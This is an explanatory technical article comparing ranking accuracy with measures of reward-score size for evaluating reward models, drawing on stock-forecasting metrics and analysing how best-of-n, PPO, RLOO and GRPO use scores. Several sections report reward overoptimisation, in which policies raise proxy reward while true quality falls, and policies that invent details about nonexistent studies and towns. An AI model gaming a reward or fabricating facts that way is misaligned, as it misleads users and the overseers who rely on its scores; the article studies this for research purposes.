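# Ranking accuracy and the size of reward scores in evaluating reward models

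## Reward models, how they are trained and how they are used

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which stands in for a human judgement of how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. A team can pay people to compare tens of thousands of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then use it to score as many new responses as training requires. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the version it starts from is called the reference policy.

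Benchmarks grade a reward model mostly on whether it gives the better of two responses to the same prompt the higher score. Two reward models that order responses equally well get the same grade, even if one of them scores a few responses far too high. It is less clear whether training with them produces equally good policies. That depends on how the scores are produced and how the training method uses them.

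### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually collect comparisons instead of ratings. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Most later work builds on the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The team took a language model already trained on human-written examples, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict which response in each pair people had preferred.

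The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, connects the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that A wins is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A should therefore win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response people chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31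 if they chose B.

### What comparisons can and cannot fix

Solving the formula for the scores gives r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)). The difference between the two scores is therefore the log-odds that A is preferred to B, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes its reward model this way. If the model fits ideally, the gaps between scores give more information than their order alone.

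Adding the same constant to two scores doesn't change the predicted preference, so scores of 103 and 102 predict the same 73% as scores of 3 and 2. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that comparisons determine a set of scores, up to one shared constant, only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects different prompts, and each prompt has its own undetermined constant. The network, not the data, determines the level of each prompt's scores. Ouyang and colleagues shift all scores by one number so that human-written answers average zero, which sets the overall level but doesn't fix the levels of different prompts relative to each other.

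The other is the unit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows where it comes from. In its derivation, every response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher sum. The Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution, where "standard" means that the scale is assumed to be one. An appendix to *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. One point of score is therefore one unit of annotator noise. If the same annotators became twice as consistent, the gap of 1 in the example would become a gap of 2, with no change in either response.

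When a reward model is fitted to comparisons, the gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably people prefer one to the other, which can differ from how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, so the fitted gap will be large even though the letters are almost equally useful.

Comparisons also measure very large gaps worst. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the information in a comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), among other factors. That product is 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Once a response wins practically every comparison, doubling its score lead hardly changes the loss, so fitting does little to correct a top score that is too high. The fit also depends on which pairs were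 compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when real preferences do not obey the formula, fitting it still finds the closest available set of probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so a pair that nobody compared has no weight.

### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for one prompt as the probability, over pairs drawn from some distribution, that

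sign(proxy(A) − proxy(B)) = sign(true(A) − true(B))

and then average over prompts. "Proxy" here is the reward model's score and "true" is the quality it is meant to measure. Only signs enter the definition, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves accuracy untouched. The choice of pairs does matter. Benchmarks mostly use responses from other models, while in training the reward model scores the policy's own, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on the former can mislead about the latter.

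Ranking accuracy became the usual measure largely because it needs only preference labels, which anyone who trains a reward model already has. It is the share of held-out comparisons that the model ranks correctly. The information coefficient (a correlation within each prompt) and pooled R-squared (a measure of squared error) need an outcome for every response, which separate pairwise choices do not supply. Accuracy is also unaffected by the arbitrary constants and unit of reward scores, so it can compare reward models whose scores run on different scales. On human data, accuracy has a ceiling, because no reward model can match every label when people contradict one another. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

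*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) keeps accuracy as the main metric but makes the test harder. Most prompts come with four responses, only one of them correct, so guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. The best reward model in the paper's results averaged 84.1 over six domains. One domain, Ties, also takes the size of score gaps into account. Its prompts have several right answers, as when a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gets credit when the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This still compares gaps within one prompt, and scaling up all the scores by the same factor would not change the result.

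Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to identify the good response and any monotonic transformation of the true reward will do that. Razin and colleagues object that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, which affects how training proceeds. The two groups have somewhat different uses in mind.

### Choosing responses and changing the policy

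The simplest use is best-of-n, which involves no training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, say 16, and the reward model scores them all. The scores serve only to pick the highest-scoring response, which goes to the user.

Policy gradient methods change the policy itself. At each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline, such as the average score of other responses to the same prompt. It then makes responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to their distance from it. In the basic method, a response six points above the baseline is reinforced twice as strongly as one three points above. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are the common versions, and they differ in how they compute the baseline and limit each update.

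Most recipes add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues subtract from each score

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference policy)

The penalty on a response is the KL coefficient, β, times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing it to the reference policy's. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, and β is 0.1, the response loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

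Reward models no longer supply all the reward in a modern training run. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how training went from InstructGPT's three steps to recipes with many stages, in which automatic checks of mathematics and code provide much of the signal. Preference-based reward models are still used for what no program can check. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined them with verifiable problems.

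### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward experiment

A policy can raise its proxy reward without getting better. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. This pattern, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, is usually called overoptimisation, or more loosely reward hacking.

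Mapping the effect in detail would have taken an enormous number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used another reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

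Gold scores rose and then fell, along curves simple enough to write down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the fits were

- best-of-n: gold(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β (here a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL coefficient) sets how fast the gain erodes. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β); the other curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller β and higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the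 gold score at a given distance, though the team cautions that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. If half the proxy's variance is noise, each extra point of proxy reward raises the gold score by half a point on average. The observed fall in the gold score must therefore come from noise with a different distribution or from some other failure. They mainly suspect responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

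The experiment's curves cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of score size, because a proxy with more parameters or more data differs in both. The score sizes were also unusual, because the labels always followed the gold score and so contained none of the noise that sets the unit of Bradley-Terry scores. The team had to rescale the proxies afterwards to make them comparable. They note that a gold model cannot reproduce the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

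The design has still become the standard simulation, and researchers have used it in settings very different from the original. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the same rise and fall when the reward comes from a written checklist. On medical questions, the gold score peaks at 31.2% around step 240 and then declines, while the proxy score climbs to 72%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) use a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard for fiction. In seven of their eight matched settings, the type of proxy judge that was less accurate on a fixed test set trained the better policy. However, those judges only pick a winner, so score size can't have affected the result.

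Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied a case closer to the two reward models of the opening question. They trained policies with RLOO and a KL penalty against two proxies of different origin, both with an accuracy of 0.798. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty, but between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold score. When asked about studies, towns and companies that do not exist, the policies trained on one proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained on the other did so in 17% to 30%, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. The policies therefore differed even though the proxies were equally accurate. However, the proxies differed in which responses they favoured as well as in how strongly, so the experiment does not isolate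 the effect of the size of the scores.

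## Two ways to score predictions: order and level

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of reward scores, so evaluating the scores also requires a measure that responds to size. People who forecast stock returns have long used both kinds of measure, because some investors only sort stocks while others must also decide how much money to put on each. They usually measure order with the information coefficient and level with pooled R-squared.

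### The information coefficient and pooled R-squared

Each month a forecasting model predicts the return of every stock in a market, and a month later the investor learns the actual returns. The stocks of one month form a group. The information coefficient, or IC, is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within a group, averaged over the groups. Filipović and Pasricha (2022), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression*, use Spearman's rank correlation, which for a month with n stocks is

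ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a stock's predicted rank and its actual rank. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Other authors correlate the returns themselves instead of their ranks, which gives Pearson's correlation. In *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020) found that the two versions gave practically identical results, but their simulations drew returns from a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare. A single extreme score can make the two versions differ. If five items are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is about 0.72. Unless stated otherwise, IC here means the Spearman version, which Lin, Su and Yang (2026)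 call the Rank IC in *LambdaRankIC*.

Pooled R-squared measures how close the predicted returns come to the actual ones:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual)²

Both sums run over every stock in every month, so months with more stocks count more. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than forecasting a return of zero for every stock, and a negative value means they are worse.

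Most other fields measure the outcomes in the denominator of R-squared from their mean, which makes the average outcome the benchmark. Filipović and Pasricha use zero because the historical average return is a much worse forecast than zero. Elsewhere, the choice can greatly change R-squared. If human ratings average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a model that predicts 3 for everything has an R-squared of 0 against the mean and 0.9 against zero. The mean is the sensible benchmark for ratings and for most things a reward model might predict.

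On US stocks from 1987 to 2016, Filipović and Pasricha's model reached a pooled R-squared of 0.78% and an IC of 5.89%, a correlation of about 0.06. These are good results for stock returns. The linear models they compared it with had R-squared values of 0.37% to 0.63%.

### Correlation, scale and bias

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1988 how R-squared, measured against the mean, depends on correlation. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, write his result in three terms:

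R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − ((m_f − m_y)/s_y)²

In this formula, r is Pearson's correlation, s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and m_f and m_y are their means. The middle term measures scale error, and the last measures bias, a constant shift. Both are squares and can only lower R-squared, so the maximum R-squared is r².

Suppose three stocks return −2%, 0% and 2%, and a model predicts −6%, 0% and 6%. The correlation is 1 and there is no bias, but the forecasts have three times the spread of the outcomes, so the scale term is (1 − 3)², or 4. R-squared is therefore 1 − 4 = −3. Calculating it from the squared errors gives the same result, because they add up to 32, against 8 if every forecast were zero, and 1 − 32/8 = −3.

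The table applies the formula to five items worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model ranks them perfectly in every row.

| Scores | Rank IC | r² | Scale term | Bias term | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (shifted by 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −3, 0, 3, 6, 9 (stretched threefold) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 (top score inflated) | 1 | 0.53 | 721.5 | 180.5 | −901.5 |

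Multiplying by one constant and adding another would fully correct the predictions in the second and third rows. The distortion in the last row is not linear, so even the best linear correction would raise R-squared only to 0.53, although the ranking is perfect.

Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, use correlation in this way, to measure how good a forecast could become after the best linear correction. They compared two sets of solar power forecasts, one tuned to minimise squared error and the other absolute error. On a skill score based on squared error, the first set scored 36.1% and the second 33.7%. After a linear correction to both, the scores were 36.4% and 36.1%, so nearly all of the gap came from calibration. Mayer and Yang point out that a forecast with a large bias also looks skilful on this measure. Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation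 and determination as measures of performance*, likewise concluded that correlation and its square are not adequate on their own for judging forecasts.

The scale term disappears when s_f/s_y equals r, which is below 1 for an imperfect forecaster. A weak forecaster therefore gets its best R-squared by making predictions that vary much less than the outcomes. Gupta and colleagues consider this a problem in hydrology, where a river model tuned to maximize R-squared tends to underestimate floods. In stock forecasting, the scale term makes a positive R-squared hard to achieve. With a correlation of 0.05, which Zhang and colleagues say a stellar model may often have, the best possible R-squared is 0.25%, and it falls below zero if the predictions have more than a tenth of the spread of the returns.

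### Sorting stocks and sizing positions

Many investors use predicted returns only to rank stocks. They buy the stocks at the top and sell short those at the bottom, betting that these will do worse. If every stock in a group gets the same amount of money, multiplying all the predictions by three doesn't change the portfolio. For this reason, Filipović and Pasricha say that R-squared is not necessarily suitable for such an investor, and they also report the IC. Even a small IC can be useful. According to Zhang and colleagues, under a normal distribution, the fifth of stocks with the highest predictions beats the lowest fifth by about 2.8 times the IC, measured in standard deviations of returns, so an IC of 0.05 gives a lead of 0.14 standard deviations.

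Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, show that trading on an indicator can be profitable even when its predictions have a negative R-squared. They studied 46 published indicators meant to predict the return of the whole US stock market. Slightly more than half had a negative R-squared on new data, measured against the running average return. They then built portfolios that bet on the market when an indicator was above its usual level and against it when it was below, or the reverse if that had worked better in the past. These portfolios did not use forecasts of the return's size. Across all the indicators, they earned a statistically significant average of 0.16% a month beyond what their exposure to the market explains.

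Guo and Wachter's explanation is that a good R-squared requires an investor to predict the size of a return as well as its direction. The investor has to estimate the size from past data, and the estimation error lowers R-squared by roughly one divided by the number of months. With 20 years of data the loss is about 0.4 percentage points, more than the 0.14% they estimate for the indicators' average true R-squared. In their example, an investor forecasts a return of 3% and the actual return is 1%. A forecast of zero would have been more accurate, but the investor who acted on the 3% forecast made money. Their evidence is about timing one market, but the same argument applies to sorting many stocks.

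Levels do matter to an investor who uses the forecast to decide how much to bet. Guo and Wachter describe an investor who values a portfolio at its expected return minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. The best share to put into stocks is then their expected return divided by the product of γ and their variance, so a forecast three times too high leads to a position three times too large. The expected gain triples, but the variance grows ninefold. If the correct position is worth 1 to this investor, the oversized one is worth −3.

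That is also the R-squared of the threefold forecast, because the two follow the same formula. When perfectly correlated forecasts with no bias are k times too large, R-squared is 2k − k², and so is the value of the investor's position relative to the correct one. At k = 2 both are zero, and the investor does no better than by staying out of the market. For someone who sizes positions by the forecast, a negative R-squared is a warning of real losses.

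Many strategies fall between these cases. Filipović and Pasricha sorted stocks into ten groups, bought the top group and sold the bottom one. With equal amounts in each stock, the yearly Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) was 2.44. It rose to 2.98 when they gave more weight to stocks with stronger predictions, so the sizes of the predictions carried information that sorting had discarded. But that strategy depends on relative sizes. If the weights always add up to the same total, tripling every prediction doesn't change them.

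Discarding size and keeping only order can also improve predictions. Quantpedia's *Getting the Target Right in Return Prediction* describes work by Cakici and Zaremba on more than 80,000 stocks in 35 countries. Models trained to predict a stock's rank did best on average, since ranks filter out noise. But where returns were widely spread or skewed, as among very small companies, models trained on magnitudes did better because a few extreme returns mattered a lot.

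### Sampling error

Coggin and Hunter warned in 1983 that an IC measured on fewer than several thousand stocks has a large sampling error. They noted that an IC for all the stocks on the New York Stock Exchange is unlikely to exceed 0.10, but an IC based on 30 of those stocks varies by plus or minus 0.35 through chance alone. When they examined the Wells Fargo and Value Line stock valuation models, sampling error accounted for all of the large differences in the models' ICs over time and all of the differences between individual analysts.

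Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. With a true IC of 0.05, 95% of the measured values fell between −0.22 and 0.33 for 50 stocks, between −0.04 and 0.13 for 500, and between 0.02 and 0.08 for 5,000. Only the sample of 5,000 was large enough to reliably detect the model's skill.

### Order measures for reward models

For a reward model, prompts replace months and the responses to each prompt replace stocks. The IC is then the rank correlation between the scores and the true quality of the responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts.

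Ranking accuracy is closely related to another rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. If there are no ties, and accuracy covers every pair of responses to the prompt,

tau = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 80% is a tau of 0.6, and guessing gives 50% and 0. Tau and accuracy therefore contain the same information.

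The IC contains slightly different information from accuracy. Lin and colleagues explain that Kendall's tau counts every misordered pair equally, while Spearman's correlation falls further when an item is far from its proper place. Suppose a reward model ranks four responses and swaps the best with the second-best and the third with the fourth. Two of the six pairs are wrong, so accuracy is 67%, and Spearman's correlation is 0.6. If another reward model puts the third-best response first and leaves the others in order, accuracy is again 67%, but the correlation is 0.4. Best-of-4 would return the second-best response with the first model and the third-best with the second. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list, the only part that best-of-n uses.

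Sampling error is a bigger problem for a single prompt than for a month of stock returns, because benchmarks have few responses per prompt. For a reward model with no skill, the rank correlation over n responses has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). With four responses that is 0.58, so the result from one prompt is almost no evidence of skill. The average correlation for a model with no skill would usually fall within about ±0.11 over 100 independent prompts, and within about ±0.04 over 1,000.

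### Pooling across prompts

Pooled R-squared also covers differences between prompts, which the IC leaves out. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and a benchmark contains equally many responses to each kind. A reward model could score responses by question difficulty alone, giving 0.9 to every response to an easy question and 0.1 to every response to a hard one. Its mean squared error is 0.09 and the variance of the outcomes is 0.25, so its R-squared is 0.64. Each score also matches the actual rate of correct answers. Yet correct and wrong answers to the same question get the same score, so the reward model is useless for choosing between them.

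Conversely, a reward model can measure every gap within a prompt correctly and still have a poor pooled R-squared, because comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the true values removes both effects, so the resulting R-squared measures how well the scores predict differences between responses to the same prompt.

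### What counts as the true level

Computing R-squared for a reward model requires a true value for every response, in the same unit as the scores. The main candidates are the probability that people prefer one response to another, human ratings, verified correctness, and the score of a gold reward model.

Preference probabilities are the best fit for checking the calibration of a Bradley-Terry reward model, because the difference between two responses' scores already predicts the probability that one is preferred to the other. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the predicted preferences occur. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives the example that events forecast with a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time. Three measures of calibration are common.

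- **Log loss** is the average of the loss used in Bradley-Terry training, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Giving every pair 50% yields 0.69.
- **Expected calibration error** groups predictions of similar size and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of cases in which the event happened. It is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each group.
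- **The calibration slope** comes from regressing the outcomes on the predictions. For probabilities, this is a logistic regression on the log-odds, and for Bradley-Terry scores the log-odds are the score gaps. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

Multiplying reward scores by three worsens the predictions as much as it did for the stock forecasts. Suppose people prefer the better response 73% of the time in every pair of a test set, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. A reward model that gives every pair this gap has a log loss of 0.58. A model that gives every pair a gap of 3 ranks the responses identically but predicts 95%. Its calibration error is 0.22, its slope is one third, and its log loss is 0.86, which is worse than predicting 50% for every pair.

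Log loss depends on both order and level. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) expresses expected loss as the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus the model's ability to tell cases apart, plus its miscalibration. In the example, those parts are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.27. The calibrated model has the same first two parts and no miscalibration, so the whole difference in loss comes from the size of the scores. Expected calibration error measures only miscalibration. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, and its calibration error is zero if the responses within each pair are in random order.

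When a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics, checked correctness works in much the same way. The outcome is 1 or 0, and all three measures apply once the score is converted into a probability of being correct. Most pairs may be ties, because two correct answers count as equally good. Order is therefore measured only on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, as the share in which the correct answer scores higher. Statisticians call this share the AUC, and Prati and Johari give half credit when the two scores are equal.

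Human ratings and gold rewards are quantities rather than probabilities, so R-squared and root mean squared error apply directly. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, and it is in the units of the rating. The calibration slope is now the slope of an ordinary regression, r × s_y/s_f, and the threefold forecasts again have a slope of one third. Raters disagree, which limits the R-squared that any model can reach. If disagreement between raters accounts for half the variance of individual ratings, a model that predicted each item's average rating exactly would still have an R-squared of only 0.5.

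A gold reward model has no such noise and can score any number of responses, but its unit is arbitrary. A proxy trained on comparisons has a different unit, so researchers have to rescale the scores before measuring error in level. If they fit the best straight line between proxy and gold scores, the scale and bias terms become zero by construction, and R-squared equals r². The test can then still detect an inflated top score, but it can no longer detect that a reward model's scores are all three times too large.

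## Which optimisation methods respond to the size of a reward

A reward model can score every response three times too high or inflate a single top score. Whether either error does harm depends on how the optimisation method uses the scores. Best-of-n ignores the size of the scores. Methods that change the policy respond to size in different ways, and some remove certain errors before they affect training.

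### Best-of-n

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt, so an order-preserving change to the scores never alters its choice. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns each response, and the formula uses the scores only to determine what share of the reference policy's responses score lower. Best-of-n also never compares scores across prompts, so offset and scale errors have no effect on it, even if they differ from prompt to prompt.

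Training can ignore size too. Amini and colleagues train a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that a single draw is about as good as the best of n. A lower bound on their training objective is

(n − 1) × average of log F − KL divergence from the reference policy

where F is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Here n does the job of the KL coefficient. When n is 1 the policy stays where it started, and as n grows it concentrates on the top-scoring response. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, reach the same objective by replacing each score with its quantile and taking the logarithm.

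### The KL-penalised optimum

Most training against a reward model tries to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For one prompt, the best possible policy π* has a simple formula, which the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also uses:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of response y, r(y) is its score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the formula, solve it for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

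β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy π. The KL divergence between π and π* is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

Because of the exponential, the size of a gap between scores can matter a great deal. If two equally likely responses score 3 and 2, the optimal policy with β = 1 produces the first e times as often as the second, or 73% of the time when it produces either. With β = 0.1, the odds are e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, the same scores predict odds of e to 1 that a person prefers the first response. A β of 0.1 therefore raises those predicted odds, and any error in them, to the tenth power.

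Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels that factor. The arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's scores therefore does not affect the optimum.

Multiplying all scores by three has the same effect as dividing β by three. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best one may therefore correct this error without noticing it. Early versions of PPO could correct it automatically because, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, they adjusted the penalty during training to reach a target KL divergence. Most current implementations keep β fixed.

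If the scale error differs between prompts, each prompt has its own effective β, and no single setting corrects them all. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely responses, worth 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. With correct scores, the optimal policy gives the better response 88% of the probability on both prompts. If the reward model stretches the gap to 3 on the first prompt and shrinks it to a third on the second, the better response gets 99.8% and 66%, an average of 83%. The same total KL divergence, split evenly between the prompts, would have given it about 90% on both, so the policy moved further than necessary on the first prompt and not far enough on the second.

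An inflated top score changes the shape of the scores within a prompt. Neither a constant nor a different β can undo that.

### Policy gradients, PPO and batch normalisation

The optimum is where training would end if it ran perfectly and for long enough. Real training moves all or part of the way there in steps. Each step reinforces or discourages a response according to its advantage, which is its score minus the baseline.

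The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) is based on the assumption that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. An error in the size of a reward can produce a wrong sign even when the ranking is perfect, because the baseline is usually an average. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2.5 and the second-best response is above it. If the top score is 100 instead, the average is 26.5, and training makes the second-best response less likely.

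For each response, RLOO uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the resulting advantage equals the score minus the average of the whole group, multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of responses. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, but a prompt with score gaps three times too large gets updates three times too large.

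PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score that the policy will get on a prompt, and subtracts this prediction from the actual score as a baseline. A constant added to the scores cancels to the extent that the critic has learned it. PPO also clips its updates, which means that it stops pushing a response's probability in one direction once an update has changed it by more than a set fraction. Clipping limits the effect of one inflated score in a single update, but the effect can still build up over many updates.

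Many PPO implementations also normalise the scores or advantages. The software described in *OpenRLHF* (2024) normalises both, using statistics from the whole batch for the advantages. The usual operation, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) calls whitening, subtracts the same average and divides by the same standard deviation for every prompt in the batch. It therefore removes errors that all prompts share but keeps the differences between prompts, whether or not they are real.

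According to a proof in *SeeUPO* (2026), normalising over the batch leaves the best policy for each update unchanged. In practice, it matters whether the KL penalty is subtracted before or after normalising. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the penalty from the score before normalising, which shrinks reward and penalty together. Dividing the scores by a standard deviation s and then subtracting the penalty has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient, β, by s. Two programs with the same nominal β can therefore train quite different policies from the same reward model.

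*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO training progressed similarly with and without reward scaling. This is consistent with the algebra for errors that all prompts share, but it does not test errors that vary between prompts or responses.

### GRPO

GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt and standardises their scores within the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

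GRPO removes both the offset and the scale of each prompt's scores, including the scale errors that give each prompt its own β in the KL-penalised optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that with groups of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so GRPO uses only the order of the two scores.

In larger groups, centring and standardising the scores preserves their relative spacing. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that these steps remove only affine changes, which multiply every score by one number and add another. A nonlinear transformation of the scores still affects training.

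Standardising rewards within a group limits the advantage any one response can receive. In a group of G responses, the maximum is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for groups of 8 and 7.9 for groups of 64. A response reaches this maximum when it scores above the others and the others are all equal, no matter how large its lead.

The table compares the methods on one prompt with four equally likely responses, whose true values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The column for the KL-penalised optimum uses β = 1.

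| Scores | Best-of-2 returns the best response | Optimum's probability for the best response | Score minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 44% | 64% | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 44% | 64% | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 44% | 95% | −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 2, 3, 100 | 44% | over 99.9% | −25.5, −24.5, −23.5, 73.5 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 |

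In the last row, GRPO reduces the inflated score to a modest advantage, but the second-best response still gets an advantage with the wrong sign, and the other three responses become almost indistinguishable.

### What GRPO's division does to small differences

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward and shrinks large ones. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups, this division has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by the standard deviation of the policy's scores on that prompt. The standard deviation falls as the policy settles on one kind of answer, which weakens the penalty.

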